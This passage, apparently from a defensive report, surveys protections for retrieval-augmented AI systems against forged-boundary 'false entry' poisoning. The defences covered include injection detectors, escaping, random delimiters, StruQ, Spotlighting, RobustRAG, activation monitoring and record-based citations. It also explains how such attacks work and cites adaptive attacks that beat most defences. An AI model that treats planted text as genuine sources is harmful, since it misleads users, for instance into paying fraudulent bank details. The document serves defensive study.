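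An operator could have another language model check the text first. In *PromptArmor* (2025), Shi, Zhu and colleagues had a model find and remove injected instructions before an agent read the text. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it missed fewer than 1% of the injections and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the clean texts. An operator could have the model look for text that poses as a separate record instead of instructions, but would have to show it one entry at a time, or it could also mistake the false record for a real one. The results on instructions don't indicate how well this would work.

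False alarms add up because the check runs on every retrieved entry. If a checker wrongly blocks 1% of clean entries and the system retrieves five for each question, about 4.9% of questions lose at least one good source (1 − 0.99⁵). MITRE doesn't specify whether "block" means dropping the whole host document or only the suspicious part. Dropping the whole document is simpler, but if the host is the staff handbook, this also removes the true answer.

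### What ATLAS recommends for the other steps

Several other mitigations apply to steps before or after the false entry. The table gives examples from release 2026.07, not every link.

| Step of the attack | Linked mitigations | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the delimiters (AML.T0069.000) | Access control (AML.M0005); guardrails | Restrict access to stored prompt templates; filter answers that reveal delimiters |
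| Planting the content (AML.T0070) | AI Red Team (AML.M0035); guardrails | Plant test content and fix what fails; reject untrusted or unsupported content |
| Making the model read a second document (AML.T0071) | Guardrails | Block nested false entries |
| Abusing an agent's tools (AML.T0053) | Restrict tool use on untrusted data (AML.M0030); guardrails | Limit automatic tool use once untrusted data is in the prompt |

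Access control would probably have done little against Zenity, which learned Copilot's delimiters by questioning Copilot rather than by opening a stored template. Filtering Copilot's answers suits that step better. But keeping the delimiters secret only delays an attacker, who can guess at common formats.

Limits on tool use can stop a poisoned document from making an agent send files or run commands. They don't prevent a false answer about the canteen, because the agent needs only the search that the user asked for to give one.

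AI Red Team is the most useful of these defences against false entries. MITRE added it on 21 July 2026 and links it to RAG poisoning. It advises teams to put controlled misleading content into realistic sources, then improve whatever let it through. A team could include a harmless false entry in that content. MITRE (2026) has also started to write playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating such exercises.

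MITRE doesn't link AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) to false RAG entry injection, which is odd because comparing the retrieval log with the prompt log is one of the few direct ways to detect the attack.

### Escaping and unpredictable boundaries

Escaping is the oldest remedy for confusion between data and structure. It means rewriting a separator wherever it occurs in the data so that it no longer works as one. In a RAG system, the software would convert look-alike characters to their ordinary forms, alter or delete every "Sheet" line inside an entry, and only then add its own "Sheet" lines. It has to repeat the search until it finds nothing, because deleting one copy can join the two halves of another.

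Escaping takes almost no computing time. Its main drawback is that it damages legitimate documents that contain the separator, such as a manual for the assistant. It also removes only exact imitations of the separator, so the model might still treat a notice headed "Page" or "Document" as a separate entry.

An operator can also add a new random code to the real boundary for each question. The prankster wrote her note days earlier, so she would have to guess the code. If it has eight random hexadecimal digits, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. This defence needs no list of forbidden strings and leaves the documents intact. However, the model must reject any boundary without the right code, and models trained on loosely formatted text may not be so strict. Nobody appears to have published data on how often a false entry gets past either defence.

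### Reserved tokens and structured queries

Training can teach a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, posted in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in 2025) divides the prompt into an instruction part and a data part. The researchers' software marks the two parts with reserved tokens and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. They then trained the model on examples in which the data sometimes contained an extra instruction, and the correct response ignored it.

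In tests on two small models, hand-written injection attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The defence requires retraining the model, however. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it this way and has to wait for the supplier to do it.

StruQ as published wouldn't stop the canteen notices, because it puts all the retrieved passages in the same data part and the notices contain no instruction for the model to ignore. A developer could extend the design by reserving a token for the start of each record and including false boundaries in the training examples, with correct answers that treat the whole host document as one source. This would address the source of the problem, which is how the model has learned to recognise the start of a document, but the proposal is untested.

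In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the model's internal vectors for all data tokens, so the difference between instructions and data no longer depends on marks in the text that someone could imitate. They reported that the model separated the two better without becoming less useful. This method too requires a modified model, and it distinguishes data from instructions but not one record from the next.

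### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is easier for the operator to set up because it works through the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) described three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The first puts markers around the untrusted text. The second replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, so the marks run throughout the text. The third encodes the whole text, for instance in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. In each version, the operator uses the prompt to explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

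In experiments on GPT versions that are now outdated, Spotlighting cut the success rate of injected instructions from more than 50% to below 2%. Marking lengthens the prompt, and encoding can reduce accuracy because a weaker model may misread the encoded text.

Later results were less favourable, at least for the simplest version. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues found in *AgentDojo* (2024) that putting markers around tool results lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o only from about 58% to 42%. Chang, Jun and Lee reported in *ChatInject* that defences written into the prompt were largely ineffective against their forged chat markers, which is worrying for any defence that relies on a model to disregard a convincing boundary. Tests with fixed attacks also overstate how well defences work in general. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks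 to 12 published defences, including Spotlighting and StruQ, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

Standard Spotlighting has the same gap as StruQ. It gives all retrieved text the same mark, so it doesn't distinguish the false notices from the real handbook. With a small change, the software could put a different, randomly chosen mark between the words of each database entry. The three canteen notices would then carry the same mark as the paragraph about the coffee machine, and the handbook would carry another. The model would have the information it needs to identify the notices and the coffee machine paragraph as one source instead of four. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would use that information.

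### Answering from one entry at a time

The defences described so far are meant to make the boundaries in a long prompt trustworthy. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead avoids combining the entries in one prompt.

The software sends the question to the model several times, each time with a single retrieved passage, and then combines the answers. In one version, it counts the important words in the answers, discards those that too few answers share, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. An attacker who controls one passage can affect only one of the separate answers, whatever she writes. For some questions, the researchers could therefore prove that no text inserted in a limited number of passages would spoil the result.

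In a small test with 500 passages and 63 attack documents, attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time without a defence and at most 0.5% of the time with RobustRAG.

Of all the published defences, this one suits false entries best, because the software separates entries using the database's own records. In the five-entry example, the host's three notices produce one answer of "Tuesday", against two of "Friday" from the handbook and the kitchen rota, so the prankster loses the majority she gained by formatting. Her claim still counts once, as it would have if she had written it plainly, which leaves her with ordinary RAG poisoning.

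That doesn't help when the host is the only entry that answers the question. An employee asking for a small supplier's bank details may have only one genuine invoice in her mailbox, or none, so a false entry would match or outnumber the genuine ones and counting entries won't protect her. The separation also fails if splitting a long document has already turned a false entry into a real one.

The method needs more model calls than ordinary RAG. Five passages take five calls, which can run at the same time, and usually a sixth to write the final answer. It also handles questions poorly when the answer is spread over several documents, because no single passage contains enough. Shen, Imana and colleagues noted in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) that earlier robust methods did poorly on long answers. Their alternative looks for contradictions between documents and keeps a large group that agree, favouring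 those that the search engine ranked higher. A host would again count as one document, as long as the software takes its documents from the database. Neither team tested its method against forged boundaries.

### Looking inside the model

RevPRAG looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2025) collected activations from answers they knew to be correct and from answers they had poisoned. They trained a small neural network to place the two kinds far apart. The system checks a new answer by comparing its activations with the stored examples. *RevPRAG* reports that the detector caught 98% of poisoned answers, with false alarms on about 1% of clean ones.

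The detector would be less useful in practice than those figures suggest. If one answer in a thousand is poisoned, it would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. It also needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. When it raises an alarm, someone still has to find the document responsible.

RevPRAG doesn't examine the boundaries between entries, so a well-made imitation of an entry is no harder for it to detect. It might catch a false entry if the resulting answer leaves the same traces as other poisoned answers. It may do worse on private facts, because part of the signal may come from a conflict between the planted text and what the model learned in training. The researchers tested it on whole planted texts, not false entries, so how well it detects false entries is unknown.

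### Citations built from database records

A citation can expose a false entry even when the answer repeats its claim. The software gives each retrieved entry an identifier and keeps the list outside the prompt. The model may cite entries only by identifier. Before the user sees the answer, the software rejects any identifier that isn't on the list and fetches the title, author and date for each valid one from the database. A simple program can therefore catch a citation to a sixth entry when the system retrieved only five. If the model cites the host entry instead, the user sees "Coffee machine note" and the prankster's name under the claim about the canteen, rather than the forged title attributed to the facilities office.

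*Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a commercial feature that does part of this. It splits supplied documents into sentences and attaches references to the exact passages behind an answer. The developer supplies the documents as separate items, so each reference can lead back to a real document. Anthropic reported that the feature improved citation recall by up to 15% compared with most developers' own methods. Recall measures how well the system finds supporting passages, so the figure doesn't show how well the feature resists attacks.

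A program can check an identifier in no noticeable time. But the developer has to keep identifiers attached to the text from the database to the screen, and some systems drop them when they join the passages together.

Such citations don't stop a false entry from influencing the model, so the answer would still be wrong. They also can't prove that the answer came from the cited entry. If a model followed the false notice but cited the handbook, its answer would pass the check on identifiers, and someone would have to compare the claim with the handbook's text to notice the mismatch. Citations protect best when the source looks wrong for the claim. For example, an employee who sees that her supplier's new account number comes from an unknown sender's email has a reason to telephone the supplier before she pays.
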